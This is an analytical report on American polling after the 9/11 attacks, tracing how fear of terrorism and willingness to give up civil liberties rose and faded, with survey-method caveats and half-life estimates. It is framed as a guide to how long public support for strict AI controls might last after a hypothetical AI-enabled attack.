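# American public willingness to trade liberty for security after 9/11, and how fast it faded

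## What was measured, and what did Americans think before September 2001?

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon outside Washington, and the fourth crashed in a field near Shanksville, Pennsylvania, after passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Within days pollsters were asking Americans whether they would give up some civil liberties to stop another attack, and far more people said yes than in the late 1990s. Much of that willingness faded over the next few years, though some security measures kept majority support throughout. The episode is one of the few well-polled cases that can help us guess how long the public would support strict controls on AI if people used an AI system to kill many others.

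A poll from mid-September 2001 reflected the reaction to the hijackings alone, while a poll from late October also reflected the anthrax scare and the first weeks of war in Afghanistan. The anthrax letters, mailed in September and October to news organizations and two US senators, killed five people. On 26 October President George W. Bush signed the USA Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to search, wiretap and collect records in terrorism investigations. On 19 November he signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which gave airport screening to a new federal agency.

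In October 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that the new security measures would become permanent features of American life, as Darren Davis recounts in *A Climate of Threat and Vulnerability*, the opening chapter of *Negative Liberty*. History gave some reason to doubt this, since American governments had normally given up their emergency powers once the emergency receded, as Corning and Singer (2008) note in *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts*.

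### How a national telephone poll works

Most of the evidence from these years comes from telephone surveys of roughly 1,000 adults. Newport, Saad and Moore (1997), in *How Polls Are Conducted*, describe Gallup's procedure. A computer takes a list of every telephone exchange in the country and adds random digits to create phone numbers. This method includes the roughly 30% of American home phones that were unlisted, which a sample from the phone book would have missed. If nobody answers, the interviewer tries again later that day or on another evening. When someone answers, the interviewer asks for a particular adult in the household, such as the one with the most recent birthday. Gallup then weights the answers. For example, if the sample has too few young people compared with the census, each young person's answer counts for a little more.

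A random sample of a thousand people can represent the whole country because chance errors shrink quickly as the sample grows. They never disappear, and what remains is called sampling error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a random sample of 1,067 people, for which the margin of error is 3 percentage points in either direction. This means that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would be within 3 points of the result from interviewing everybody. Doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the margin only to 2 points, so few firms pay for it.

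A change between two polls is harder to measure than the level in one, because both polls have error. With two polls of 1,000 people each, the margin of error on the difference is a little over 4 points, so a drop from 60% to 57% may be noise. Many of the year-to-year changes after 2001 are about that small. A series of polls moving in one direction is better evidence of change than any single pair.

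Election results provide a check on polling. Gallup's *Yes, Polling Works* reports that 51% of 715 likely voters planned to vote Republican in the 2002 congressional elections, and about 51.7% of the actual vote was Republican. Answers about civil liberties can't be checked this way, and the margin of error leaves out some sources of error, such as people refusing to take part. Corning and Singer cite an estimate that 20 national media surveys had an average response rate of 22%. They suspect that a good share of the people most worried about privacy refuse, which would make the public look somewhat more relaxed about surveillance than it was. The evidence on the effect of refusals is fairly reassuring. When Pew ran one survey with a 25% response rate and a more persistent one that reached 50%, the answers differed significantly on only 7 of 84 items. A steady bias also distorts a trend less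 than a level, because it shifts every reading the same way.

Wording is the bigger problem. Pollsters can reliably compare opinion on two dates only if they asked the same question both times. In Government Technology's coverage of a September 2001 Pew survey, a Pew official compared that survey's 70% opposition to government monitoring of calls and e-mails with a 1994 Gallup poll in which 79% wanted all telephone conversations kept private. The official granted that the questions differed but still called the drop meaningful. However, the Gallup question was about the privacy of phone calls in general, while the Pew question was about a measure to curb terrorism, so nobody can say how much of the 9-point difference came from the attacks and how much from the wording. Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, in which random halves of the sample hear different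 versions of a question.

Even identical wording does not quite make two polls comparable. Earlier questions in an interview affect the answers to later ones. In a December 2008 experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 88% of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country when the interviewer had just asked about President Bush, compared with 78% when the interviewer had not. Pew also moved its American surveys from the telephone to an online panel between about 2014 and 2020, which complicates some comparisons between recent figures and those of 2001. The meaning of a phrase can also change while its wording stays the same, which *Comparability of Measurement in Public Opinion Polls* treats as equivalent to rewriting the question. "Giving up some civil liberties" may have been an abstraction to someone who heard it in 1997, but by 2002 the same person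 could have had the Patriot Act or airport security lines in mind.

Nearly all of these polls draw a new sample each time, so they can show that the national total changed but not which people changed their answers. Only a panel survey, which interviews the same people again, can identify those people.

### Fear, trade-offs and named measures

The polls asked about three different things, which are often grouped as "support for security" but did not rise and fall together.

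Some survey questions measured fear. *Two Decades Later, the Enduring Legacy of 9/11* (Pew Research Center, 2021) reports that in the autumn of 2001, 28% of Americans were very worried about another attack and 45% were somewhat worried. Worry that the country will be attacked is called sociotropic threat. Other questions ask whether people worry about themselves or their families, and a person in rural Nebraska might well answer the two kinds of question differently.

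A trade-off question asks respondents to weigh civil liberties against safety from terrorism, or to choose between them. Such questions are crude, and Corning and Singer call them artificial because they present the conflict in all-or-nothing terms. Davis goes further and argues that the idea of a trade-off was itself a framing that officials and the media promoted after the attacks. An older tradition of political thought, which includes John Locke, holds that people need security to enjoy liberty at all. Still, if pollsters repeat a crude question in the same words for years, the answers can show how opinion changes, even though the level on any one day should not be given much weight.

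The remaining questions name a measure and ask for a yes or a no. Pew Research Center's *American Psyche Reeling From Terror Attacks* (2001), a survey from the week of the attacks, shows that answers to these questions can differ widely from answers to the general question and from each other. Accepting "some" loss of liberty therefore reveals little about which loss a person has in mind. About 55% of respondents thought that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties. While 70% supported a national identity card that citizens would have to carry at all times, only 26% would let the government monitor their own phone calls and e-mails. Gallup found in the same month that only 29% would let police stop people at random on the street and search their belongings.

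### How to measure a fading majority

This report uses four terms to describe how fast support faded, defined here with an invented example. If 30% of the public supports a measure before an attack and 62% supports it just afterwards, the baseline is 30% and the excess is the 32 points above it. The half-life is the time the excess takes to halve. If support drops to 46% after a year, the excess is down to 16 points, so the half-life is twelve months. The majority window is the time during which more than half of the public supports the measure, and here it lasts about eight months.

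Now give two other measures the same 32-point jump and the same half-life, but start them from higher baselines:

| Baseline | Just after the attack | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | Majority window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 46% | 38% | 34% | about 8 months |
| 45% | 77% | 61% | 53% | 49% | about 32 months |
| 60% | 92% | 76% | 68% | 64% | never closes |

The public mood fades equally fast in all three rows, but the majority lasts eight months in one and indefinitely in another. If baseline support B is below 50% and an initial excess E lifts support above 50%, the majority lasts h × log₂(E ÷ (50 − B)), where h is the half-life of the excess. This duration depends heavily on the baseline, which makes the polls from before September 2001 important.

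In practice, support may stop falling before it reaches the baseline, or a new attack may push it back up. Polls are also far apart, so calculating a half-life from real data usually means drawing a line between two readings taken months apart, which gives only a rough estimate.

### Opinion before the attacks

Three trade-off questions have a usable reading from before September 2001. They give very different pictures.

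In April 1997 Pew asked whether it would be "necessary for the average person to give up some civil liberties" to curb terrorism, and 29% said yes while 62% said no. This is the best baseline of the three because the figure was stable (Pew got 30% in March 1996) and neither poll came right after a major attack at home. The *Los Angeles Times* had found 49% in April 1995, a week after the Oklahoma City bombing. The rise from 29% to 55% in September 2001 is 26 points, with a margin of error on the difference of about 5. It is less clear what the question measures, because it asks people to predict what will be necessary, and a committed civil libertarian could answer yes with regret.

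Fox News asked about willingness instead. Its pollster, Opinion Dynamics, asked 900 registered voters on 9 and 10 May 2001 whether they would give up some of their personal freedom to reduce the threat of terrorism, and 33% said they would. This is the closest reading to the attacks, which came four months later. But it is a single poll and left out adults who were not registered to vote, so it deserves a little less weight than Pew's matching pair.

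Those two results suggest that about three in ten Americans would consider trading liberty for security, but the third result is much higher. In August 1996, NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal* asked 1,203 adults about new laws to strengthen security against terrorism, "even if that meant reducing privacy protections" such as the limits on government searches and wiretaps. Corning and Singer report that 69% supported such laws. This support, five years before 9/11, was higher than the 55% that Pew's question drew in the week of the attacks.

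Timing probably explains part of the 69%. Trans World Airlines Flight 800 had exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, and many people suspected a bomb, although investigators later blamed a fuel tank. On 27 July a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics, six days before the interviewing began. The figure may therefore be higher than it would have been in a quiet year.

Timing seems unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 40 points, however. Even the week after Oklahoma City, a far deadlier attack, Pew's question had not reached 50%. The more plausible reason lies in what the questions offered. All of them mentioned terrorism, but Pew and Fox asked people to part with liberties or freedom and were vague about what they would get for it. The NBC question put the purpose first, in the form of stronger security laws, and brought in the cost to privacy second. Asked that way, most Americans were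 already prepared to pay. (Polls from after 2001 allow a proper test of how much wording can do.)

Americans in the 1990s also cared about privacy. By the end of the decade, roughly nine in ten told the Harris poll they were very or somewhat concerned about threats to their personal privacy. When the *Los Angeles Times* asked in April 1995 which was the greater worry, 44% named new laws that would restrict civil liberties too much and 40% named a failure to pass strong ones. People held both views at once, and which one a poll found depended heavily on the question.

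There is no single pre-9/11 level of willingness to compare the surge with, so each trend needs its own baseline. Many of the named measures don't have one. The Harris series, which Corning and Singer use to follow ten surveillance measures through 2006, began on 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks. It captures the peak and the decline but not the starting level, so it can be used to measure the majority window for those policies but not the half-life.

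## How fast did fear of terrorism fade?

Fear of terrorism fell steeply in the first two months after the attacks and then more or less stopped falling. The best evidence comes from a question that Gallup has asked since 1995, which gives fear a baseline. Interviewers ask how worried people are that they or someone in their family will become a victim of terrorism, and Gallup usually adds the "very worried" and the "somewhat worried" together. Gallup (2026) lists the readings up to August 2026 along with the changes in wording. These matter most for measuring the decline:

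| Date | Very or somewhat worried | Very worried | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1998 | 32% | 10% | One night; different wording |
| 7–9 April 2000 | 24% | 4% | Half-sample |
| 11 September 2001 | 58% | 23% | One night; "a terrorist attack" in place of "terrorism" until November |
| 14–15 September | 51% | 18% | |
| 21–22 September | 49% | 14% | |
| 5–6 October | 59% | 24% | |
| 11–14 October | 51% | 18% | |
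| 19–21 October | 43% | 13% | |
| 2–4 November | 40% and 39% | 10% and 11% | Old and new wording, a half-sample each |
| 26–27 November | 35% | 8% | New wording from here on |

The two readings from before the attacks are 8 points apart, and neither is ideal. In August 1998 Gallup asked only about family members, and about an attack like the Oklahoma City bombing. It took that poll on the day US missiles struck Afghanistan and Sudan in retaliation for the bombing of two American embassies, so terrorism was in the news. April 2000 was quieter and the question had today's wording, but Gallup asked it of only half the sample. The April figure is probably the better guide to normal times, though it is the lowest in the whole series. Worry was at 42% just after the Oklahoma City bombing and at 39% in July 1996, days after TWA Flight 800 crashed.

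In a Gallup poll of 619 people on the night of 11 September, 58% were worried, with a margin of error of 4 points. *Even After Attacks, Majority of Americans Not Living in Fear of Terrorism* (Saad and Carroll, 2001) reported that only 18% were very worried by that weekend. It also collected other pollsters' questions from the same days, and the answers varied widely. In a CBS News and *New York Times* poll, 39% were very concerned about an attack in their area, while 71% told NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal* that they were at least somewhat concerned about terrorist violence near their home or workplace. As with the trade-off questions, the trend is more informative than the level.

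Gallup's *Impact of the Attacks on America* (2001) reported that fear was already declining in late September. News of the first case in the anthrax letter attacks broke on 4 October, and over the next two days worry rose to 59%, its highest level on record. Gallup's *Fear of Terrorism Subsides Despite Persistent Concerns About Nation's Security* (2001) links the surge to that news, and the timing fits. The record is only a point above the reading from 11 September, so it is safer to treat the two peaks as about equal.

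Fear then fell, but not because people grew more confident that the government could stop attacks. In late September, 32% were extremely or very confident that the country could prevent major acts of terrorism, compared with 29% in late November.

### How long the excess took to halve

Fear of terrorism fell from 59% in early October 2001 to 39% four weeks later. The August 1998 level was 32%, so the excess over that baseline fell from 27 points to 7, about a quarter of its earlier size. The excess therefore halved about twice in four weeks, a half-life of about two weeks.

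The half-life is h = t ÷ log₂(E₁ ÷ E₂), where t is the time between two polls and E₁ and E₂ are the excess over the baseline in the earlier and later poll. With the April 2000 baseline, the excess fell from 35 points to 15 in 28 days, so the half-life was 28 ÷ log₂(35 ÷ 15) = 28 ÷ 1.22, or about 23 days.

Both figures are rough because the November reading is imprecise. Gallup was changing its question wording that weekend and split its 1,012 respondents into two groups (*Americans Now Less Concerned About Being Terrorism Victim*, 2001). It asked 468 people about "a terrorist attack", the old wording, and 40% were worried. It asked the other 544 about "terrorism", the new wording, and 39% were worried. Each group's result has a margin of error of 5 points, so the true figure behind the 39% could be anywhere from 34% to 44%. Across that range, the half-life could be as short as one week or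 as long as five, depending on the baseline.

The change of wording amounted to a small split-sample experiment, which gave no sign that the new phrase changed the answers. It is therefore reasonable to pool the two groups, which cuts the margin of error to 3 points and narrows the range for the half-life to between 11 and 30 days. The true range is wider, because the October peak and the baselines have sampling errors too. Worry also fell from 58% on the night of the attacks to 49% on 21–22 September, before anyone had heard of the anthrax letters. That implies a half-life of 17 days with the 1998 baseline and 24 with the 2000 one, close to the October figures.

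A halving time of two to three weeks therefore describes the first fall in worry fairly well, but it predicts later levels badly. If the excess over the April 2000 baseline had kept halving every 23 days, worry would have fallen to about 25% by early February 2002. Gallup found 35% that month and 45% in March.

Fear of terrorism had leveled off by 2002. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who were worried averaged 39% in 2002, 38% in 2003, 39% in 2004 and 41% in 2005, and was slightly higher in the few polls from 2006 and 2007. The lowest reading since the attacks, 28%, came in January 2004, a few weeks after US troops captured Saddam Hussein, but worry was back at 40% by February. From then until April 2013, every reading was between 34% and 47%.

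A little over half of the rise in fear since April 2000 disappeared within a month of the October peak, and most of the rest lasted for years. Intense fear dropped further, with the share who were very worried falling from 24% to 8% in seven weeks. That share averaged about 10% from 2002 to 2007, compared with 4% before the attacks.

### Expecting an attack, and thinking about it

Worry about one's own family is only one way to measure the public's state of mind. Gallup also asked how likely further terrorism in the United States was "over the next several weeks", and it asked people to name the country's most important problem, the usual measure of salience. The three measures behaved quite differently:

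| | Peak, October 2001 | September 2002 | 2010–2011 | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about being a victim | 59% | 38% | 36% (August 2011) | 37% (August 2026) |
| Think an attack is likely within weeks | 85% | 60% | 38% (August 2011) | 60% (June 2017) |
| Name terrorism as the top problem | 46% | 19% | 1% (August 2010) | under 1% (August 2026) |

Americans' expectation of another attack kept rising after their personal fear had begun to fall. In Gallup's *Terrorism* trend tables, 66% thought an attack likely in late September 2001, 83% on 7 October, when the bombing of Afghanistan began, and 85% on 19–21 October. By then, worry about being a victim had fallen 16 points from its peak. These trends are compatible because most people expected the next attack to happen somewhere else. In early November, about three-quarters thought further terrorism was likely in the country,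 but only 23% thought it likely in their own community, and only 10% of Midwesterners did.

Gallup first asked whether people thought another attack was likely after 9/11, so its data can show how long a majority thought so, but not how long the rise from pre-attack levels took to fade by half. The share first fell below 50% in July 2003, 22 months after the attacks, when it was 40%. *Public Concern About Terrorism at Post-9/11 Low* (Carlson, 2003) suggested that the end of heavy fighting in Iraq and a lower official alert level had probably contributed to the drop. That poll sampled only about 500 people, and the share returned to a majority the next month, but by 2009 it was down to 39%.

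The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's top problem declined more slowly than fear at first, but it eventually fell almost to zero. On 7–10 September 2001 it was below 0.5%, according to Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010). Gallup found 46% in mid-October, 37% in early November and 19% in September 2002. With a baseline near zero, the fall from 46% to 19% implies a half-life of between eight and nine months. The share was still 11% in September 2006, but by June 2009 it was 1%, according to Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* (2009). Mentions jumped after later plots and attacks but soon subsided.

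Even when few Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem, many still took it seriously when pollsters asked about it directly. People answering the top-problem question weigh terrorism against everything else that bothers them, which after 2003 included the war in Iraq and then a deep recession. In the month when 1% called terrorism the top problem, 36% were worried that it would strike them or their families, and 83% thought the country still needed the security measures it had adopted after the attacks. Pew Research Center found that 83% wanted defending against terrorism to be a top priority for the president and Congress in January 2002, and 73% still did in January 2018.

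### Did fear decline at all?

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer who studies risk, find the persistence of fear more remarkable than its decline. Their *Terrorism In the American Psyche* (2015) describes a "long-term, routinized, mass anxiety" that showed little sign of waning after 2001. On Gallup's question, 35% to 40% were worried at the end of 2001, and that level held.

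Their longer paper for the Cato Institute sorts the poll questions into two groups. On some, including Gallup's, concern rose sharply, fell within months and then held steady. On others, it never fell. Just after 9/11, over 70% of Americans thought another attack that would kill large numbers of people was likely "in the near future," and about as many thought so in late 2013.

Mueller and Stewart find it odd that fear persisted, because there were many reasons for it to fade. No attack on the scale of 9/11 followed. Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States, and American forces killed Osama bin Laden. The government also spent over a trillion extra dollars on domestic security. Respondents weren't just answering by reflex, since the fear they reported rose and fell with events.

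One explanation for why fear lasted after 9/11 is that people saw the attackers as agents of a hidden and hostile foreign movement, much as they had once seen American communists. In 1954, about 40% of the public thought domestic communists were a great or very great danger, and that share barely fell over the next ten years, although the press lost interest. Fear faded within a few years after the Oklahoma City bombing, which was carried out by an American with no foreign movement behind him.

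Fear of terrorism fell quickly at first and then stayed roughly level. Worry on Gallup's question fell by 24 points in the seven weeks between early October and late November 2001, then rose by 2 points in the almost 25 years to August 2026. A comparison that starts at the end of 2001 therefore misses the decline entirely. This matters for policy because a measure that needed acute fear to stay popular would have had only weeks, while one that needed only steady background worry could have lasted for decades.

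Other parts of Mueller and Stewart's case are weaker. Most of the questions on which concern never fell are about whether people expect attacks, and people can expect an attack without worrying much about it. PBS NewsHour's *Most Americans think future includes terrorism* (2013) reported that in April 2013, just after the Boston Marathon bombing, 75% told Pew that occasional acts of terrorism would be part of American life, but only about a fifth were very worried about another attack soon. Pew's question about worry is better evidence for Mueller and Stewart. In the autumn of 2001, 73% were very or somewhat worried about another attack, and Pew Research Center's *Terrorism Worries Little Changed; Most Give Government Good Marks for Reducing Threat* (2015) puts the figure for January 2015 at 64%. This question measures sociotropic threat, or perceived threat to the country, which seems to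 have dropped far less than personal fear.

Worry about terrorism fell from 42% in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, to 24% in 2000. Some of that drop may come from the wording, since only the 1995 question named the bombing, so the contrast with the trend after 9/11 is less certain than it looks.

The averages may also overstate the height of the plateau by a few points, because pollsters tend to ask about terrorism when it is in the news. Several of Gallup's higher readings came just after an attack or a plot, such as the 47% of July 2005, two weeks after the London bombings. Readings from quieter times, such as January and June 2005, June 2009 and August 2011, were 36% to 38%, still well above the 24% of April 2000.

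### Fear in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026 Gallup found 37% of Americans worried about terrorism, almost the same as the 36% in August 2021. Gallup's series is one of the more comparable over the quarter-century because the wording has not changed since November 2001 and Gallup still interviews by telephone, though at least 80% of respondents are now on cell phones. Worry differed little by party, with 40% of Republicans, 35% of independents and 36% of Democrats worried.

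The age pattern has reversed. In September 2001 young adults were the most frightened, with 23% of those under 30 very worried compared with 11% of those 65 and older. Now, according to Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026), 28% of adults under 30 are at least somewhat worried, compared with 44% of those 65 and older. Everyone in the younger group was five or younger at the time of the attacks. Gracia and Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, found a similar gap in an online Pew survey from April 2026, in which 23% of the youngest adults and 51% of the oldest called international terrorism a very big problem. Among all adults, 38% called it a very big problem, which placed it near the bottom of a list of 13 problems.

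Concern about the threat to the country has fallen further than personal worry. About nine in ten Americans called international terrorism a critical threat in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2002 survey. That share was down to 58% in 2022 (Smeltz and Sullivan, 2022, *21 Years after 9/11, Americans Are Less Concerned about Terrorism*) and 55% in July 2025 (El Baz, 2025, *Steady Decline in American Concerns About Terrorism*). In a separate Gallup series (2025), the share who worry "a great deal" about future attacks in the United States fell from 49% in March 2002 to 31% in 2020, then rose to 40% in March 2025. Mueller and Stewart had partly expected this pattern. Based on the communist precedent, they thought any real erosion would come in the second decade and would be modest.

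Almost no Americans now name terrorism as their top concern. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) cites Gallup's August figure of less than 1%. Washington Examiner's *Twenty-five years later, polls show what Sept. 11 changed* (2026) notes that many pollsters updated their 9/11 questions for years but no longer do. Gallup's last two readings of personal worry were five years apart, so they would have missed a brief rise or fall in between.

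Some of the 37% who worry about terrorism today are probably afraid of a different kind of attacker from the one people feared in 2001. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll finds Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign threats* (2026) reported that 33% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in late August 2026 picked domestic terrorism as the largest threat to the safety of average Americans, while 20% picked foreign terrorism.

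## How fast did the general willingness to give up liberties fade?

Willingness to give up liberties faded far more slowly than fear did. By late November 2001, personal worry about terrorism had fallen about two-thirds of the way back to its baseline. But in January 2002, the share of Americans who thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties was the same as in the week of the attacks. That share then fell for two and a half years and settled about 11 percentage points above its 1990s level.

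Pollsters repeated four trade-off questions often enough to show a trend. Pew and Fox News had first asked theirs before the attacks. Pew asked whether it would be "necessary for the average person to give up some civil liberties" to curb terrorism, and Fox News asked whether people would give up some of their own personal freedom to reduce the threat. Gallup offered two statements in rotating order: the government should take "all steps necessary" to prevent more terrorism, "even if it means your basic civil liberties would be violated," or it should take steps, "but not if those steps would violate your basic civil liberties." Since 2011, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, has asked whether the government sometimes has to sacrifice rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, or never does.

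Pew's readings are in the trend tables of its *August 2011 Political Survey* (2011), and Gallup publishes its own series. Most of the Fox readings are in *America and the War on Terrorism* (2008), a collection of polls by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The last Fox reading is from *Polls Show Little Support for Expanding Government Surveillance* (2013), a notice by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. AP-NORC's figures are in its *Civil liberties and security* (2021) and *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023).

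| Date | Pew: necessary | Fox: willing | Gallup: all steps | AP-NORC: sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 29% (April 1997) | 33% (May 2001) | | |
| September–October 2001 | 55% | 71% | | |
| January 2002 | 55% | | 47% | |
| June 2002 | 49% | 64% | 40% | |
| September 2002 | | 61% | 33% | |
| April 2003 | | | 33% | |
| August 2003 | 44% | | 29% | |
| November 2003 | | | 31% | |
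| July 2004 | 38% | | | |
| July 2005 | 40% | 64% | | |
| December 2005–January 2006 | | 61% | 31% | |
| May 2006 | | 54% | | |
| September 2006 | 43% | | | |
| January 2007 | 40% | | | |
| April 2009 | 27% | | | |
| July–August 2011 | 40% | | 25% | 64% |
| April 2013 | | 43% | | |
| 2015 | | | 30% | just over half |
| August 2021 | | | | 54% |
| March 2023 | | | | about half |

The polls asked different questions, so their levels differ widely, and only the change within a column shows how fast willingness faded. In 2004, 2005 and September 2006, Pew asked whether giving up liberties "is" necessary instead of whether it "will be." This probably made little difference, since 43% said yes to the new wording in September 2006 and 40% said yes to the old one a few months later.

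How long a majority lasted depends heavily on the poll. Pew no longer found one by June 2002, nine months after the attacks, when 49% said it would be necessary to give up some civil liberties and 45% said it would not. *Newsweek* asked the question in the same words a week later and found a tie at 46%. Pew Research Center's *The 2004 Political Landscape* notes that in August 2003, for the first time since the attacks, half the public said the sacrifice would not be necessary. In Fox's polls, the majority lasted until at least May 2006, more than four and a half years after the attacks. Gallup's question did not produce a majority even in January 2002.

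On two other questions, majorities remained large through 2006. CBS News asked whether Americans would have to give up some personal freedoms to make the country safe from terrorist attacks, and 74% said yes in September 2001, compared with 68% in August 2006. ABC News asked whether it was more important to investigate possible terrorist threats, even if that intruded on personal privacy, or to respect privacy, even if that limited investigations. The share who put investigation first fell from 79% in June 2002 to 63% in December 2006, though ABC had by then replaced "the FBI" in the question with "the federal government."

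### Willingness outlasted fear

The best evidence that willingness to give up liberties faded more slowly than fear comes from two Pew surveys, conducted on 13–17 September 2001 and 9–13 January 2002. Both found 55% willing, so the 26-point increase since 1997 had not shrunk after four months.

Distress had faded long before then. In the September survey, 71% said they had felt depressed in the past few days because of concerns about terrorism. By early November that share had fallen to 24%, according to Pew polls that AEI collected. The share who had trouble sleeping fell from 33% to 12% in a month. Personal worry on Gallup's question had also dropped, from 35 points above its April 2000 level to 11 points above it.

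A sampling error of about 4 points could hide a small decline behind the flat 55%. Pew's September figure may also have been low, since two other polls that month used the same wording and got higher results. The *Los Angeles Times* found 61% on 13–14 September, and *Newsweek* found 63% a week later. If 63% was the true peak, the excess fell from 34 points to 26 by January, a loss of about a quarter, which is still far less than the decline in fear. Answers to other questions also changed slowly at first. CBS's 74% was still 72% in April 2002, and the excess on the Fox question had fallen only from 38 points to 31 by June.

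Answers to one trade-off question did change as fast as fear did. Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would fail to pass strong new anti-terrorism laws or that it would pass laws that restricted the average person's civil liberties too much. The share more worried about civil liberties rose from 34% in September to 45% in January, while the other question in the same two surveys got 55% both times. CBS and the *New York Times* had already found 45% in early December. The share was 44% in April 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, so this concern had returned to its 1995 level within three months of 9/11.

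The two results are compatible. When Pew asked in September, new laws were still a prospect, but by January the Patriot Act had been in force for over two months. People could still believe that some sacrifice was necessary while being wary of more legislation. The lag therefore applies to the principle of a trade-off, and the 55% figure from January 2002 is poor evidence that the public would have welcomed further restrictions.

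Willingness to give up liberties fell as fear had, but roughly two years later. In Pew's polls, the share willing fell below 42%, halfway back to its baseline, between August 2003 and July 2004. Fear had reached its own halfway point by early November 2001.

Worry and willingness to give up liberties both then leveled off. Worry averaged about 39% in the years after 2001, 15 points above its baseline, compared with 35 points at its peak. Willingness averaged about 40% across the four Pew readings between July 2004 and January 2007, 11 points above its baseline, compared with 26 at its peak. In each case, a little over 40% of the original rise remained. The match is partly luck, because it depends on the baselines. Measured from the higher August 1998 reading, only about a quarter of the rise in worry remained.

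### Half-lives of four and five years

In Pew's polls, the excess fell from 26 points in September 2001 to 11 in January 2007, a half-life of about 4.3 years (5.3 ÷ log₂(26 ÷ 11)). On the Fox question, it fell from 38 points in October 2001 to 21 in May 2006, a half-life of about 5.4 years (4.6 ÷ log₂(38 ÷ 21)). Personal worry fell much faster at first, with a half-life of two to three weeks.

These estimates depend heavily on the last poll in each calculation. If Pew's 2007 result was off by 3 points, the true half-life could be anywhere from three to six years. The Fox estimate is even less certain. In January 2006, 61% were still willing to give up some freedom, which implies a half-life of almost ten years. Four months later the share was 54%, which implies a half-life of about five.

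News about government surveillance may explain that drop. In December 2005 the government confirmed that it was monitoring some communications without warrants, and in May 2006 the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was building a database of telephone records. Corning and Singer suggest that people may have realized they were already giving up more freedom than they had thought, and so became less willing to give up more.

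A single half-life also fits Pew's trend poorly. The next table compares Pew's readings with two curves. In the first, the excess over the 29% baseline halves every 4.3 years. In the second, the share starts at 55% in January 2002 and falls toward a plateau of 40%, with the gap halving every nine months.

| Date | Pew's reading | Halving every 4.3 years toward 29% | Halving every 9 months toward 40% |
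|---|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| June 2002 | 49% | 52% | 50% |
| August 2003 | 44% | 48% | 44% |
| July 2004 | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| July 2005 | 40% | 43% | 41% |
| September 2006 | 43% | 41% | 40% |
| January 2007 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| April 2009 | 27% | 37% | 40% |
| August 2011 | 40% | 34% | 40% |

Nearly all of the decline to 2007 came in the two and a half years after January 2002, and then it stopped. The first curve, a slow drift back to normal, doesn't match that pattern. The second curve stays within about 3 points of every reading through January 2007. This is weaker support than it seems, because it's easy to get a decent fit by choosing the plateau and the speed after seeing the data. Still, a fast fall to a plateau describes those years better than a half-life of four years.

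Answers to Gallup's question followed a similar path. The share willing to accept violations of their liberties fell from 47% to 33% between January and September 2002, then stayed between 25% and 33% for almost 13 years. Moore (2005), in *Americans Protective of Civil Rights*, already described the September 2002 split as having persisted. Four of the seven readings from September 2002 on come from half-samples with a margin of error of about 5 points, so small changes between readings mean little. Gallup did not ask the question before the attacks or in the autumn of 2001, so the series has no baseline and no half-life in the sense used for Pew and Fox.

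Neither curve fits Pew's 2009 and 2011 results. In April 2009 only 27% thought giving up liberties was necessary, slightly fewer than in 1997, so the post-9/11 excess was gone. By August 2011 the share was back at 40%. Exponential decay cannot produce a rebound, and sampling error is too small to explain a 13-point fall followed by a 13-point rise.

Personal fear can't explain the drop either, since Gallup found about as many people worried in June 2009 as in August 2011. But by the spring of 2009, the country was in a deep recession, hardly anyone named terrorism as its main problem, and a new president had just taken office. The drop was especially sharp among Republicans (Heimlich, 2009, *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety*).

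The 2011 reading may be somewhat too high. Pew took that poll three weeks before the tenth anniversary and asked only 732 people this question. Interviewers had already asked them where they were when they heard about the attacks, whether the attacks had changed life in America, and how well the government was reducing the threat. Being reminded of 9/11 for several minutes could easily raise the share who think sacrifices are necessary. In the same month, Gallup recorded the lowest reading ever on its own question, 25%. Willingness in those years was probably between Pew's two figures, but the polls don't show where.

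### Had the government gone too far?

Since 2004 Pew has also asked people to judge the policies already in place. It asks whether they are more concerned that anti-terrorism policies "have gone too far in restricting the average person's civil liberties" or "have not gone far enough to adequately protect the country." The answers do not decay at all. They swing with events:

| Date | Not far enough | Too far | In the news |
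|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | 49% | 29% | |
| August 2006 | 55% | 26% | British police foil a plot to bomb transatlantic flights |
| February 2008 | 47% | 36% | |
| 2009 | 40% | 36% | Recession |
| January 2010 | 58% | 27% | Attempted bombing of an airliner bound for Detroit |
| July 2013 | 35% | 47% | Leaks about NSA surveillance |
| Late 2013 | 39% | 44% | |
| December 2015 | 56% | 28% | Attacks in Paris and San Bernardino |

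In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's collection of telephone and internet data. Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* reported that in July, more people were concerned that anti-terrorism policies went too far in restricting liberties than that they did too little to protect the country, for the first time since Pew began asking the question. The share saying "too far" had risen 15 points since October 2010. Still, 50% approved of the data collection and 44% disapproved.

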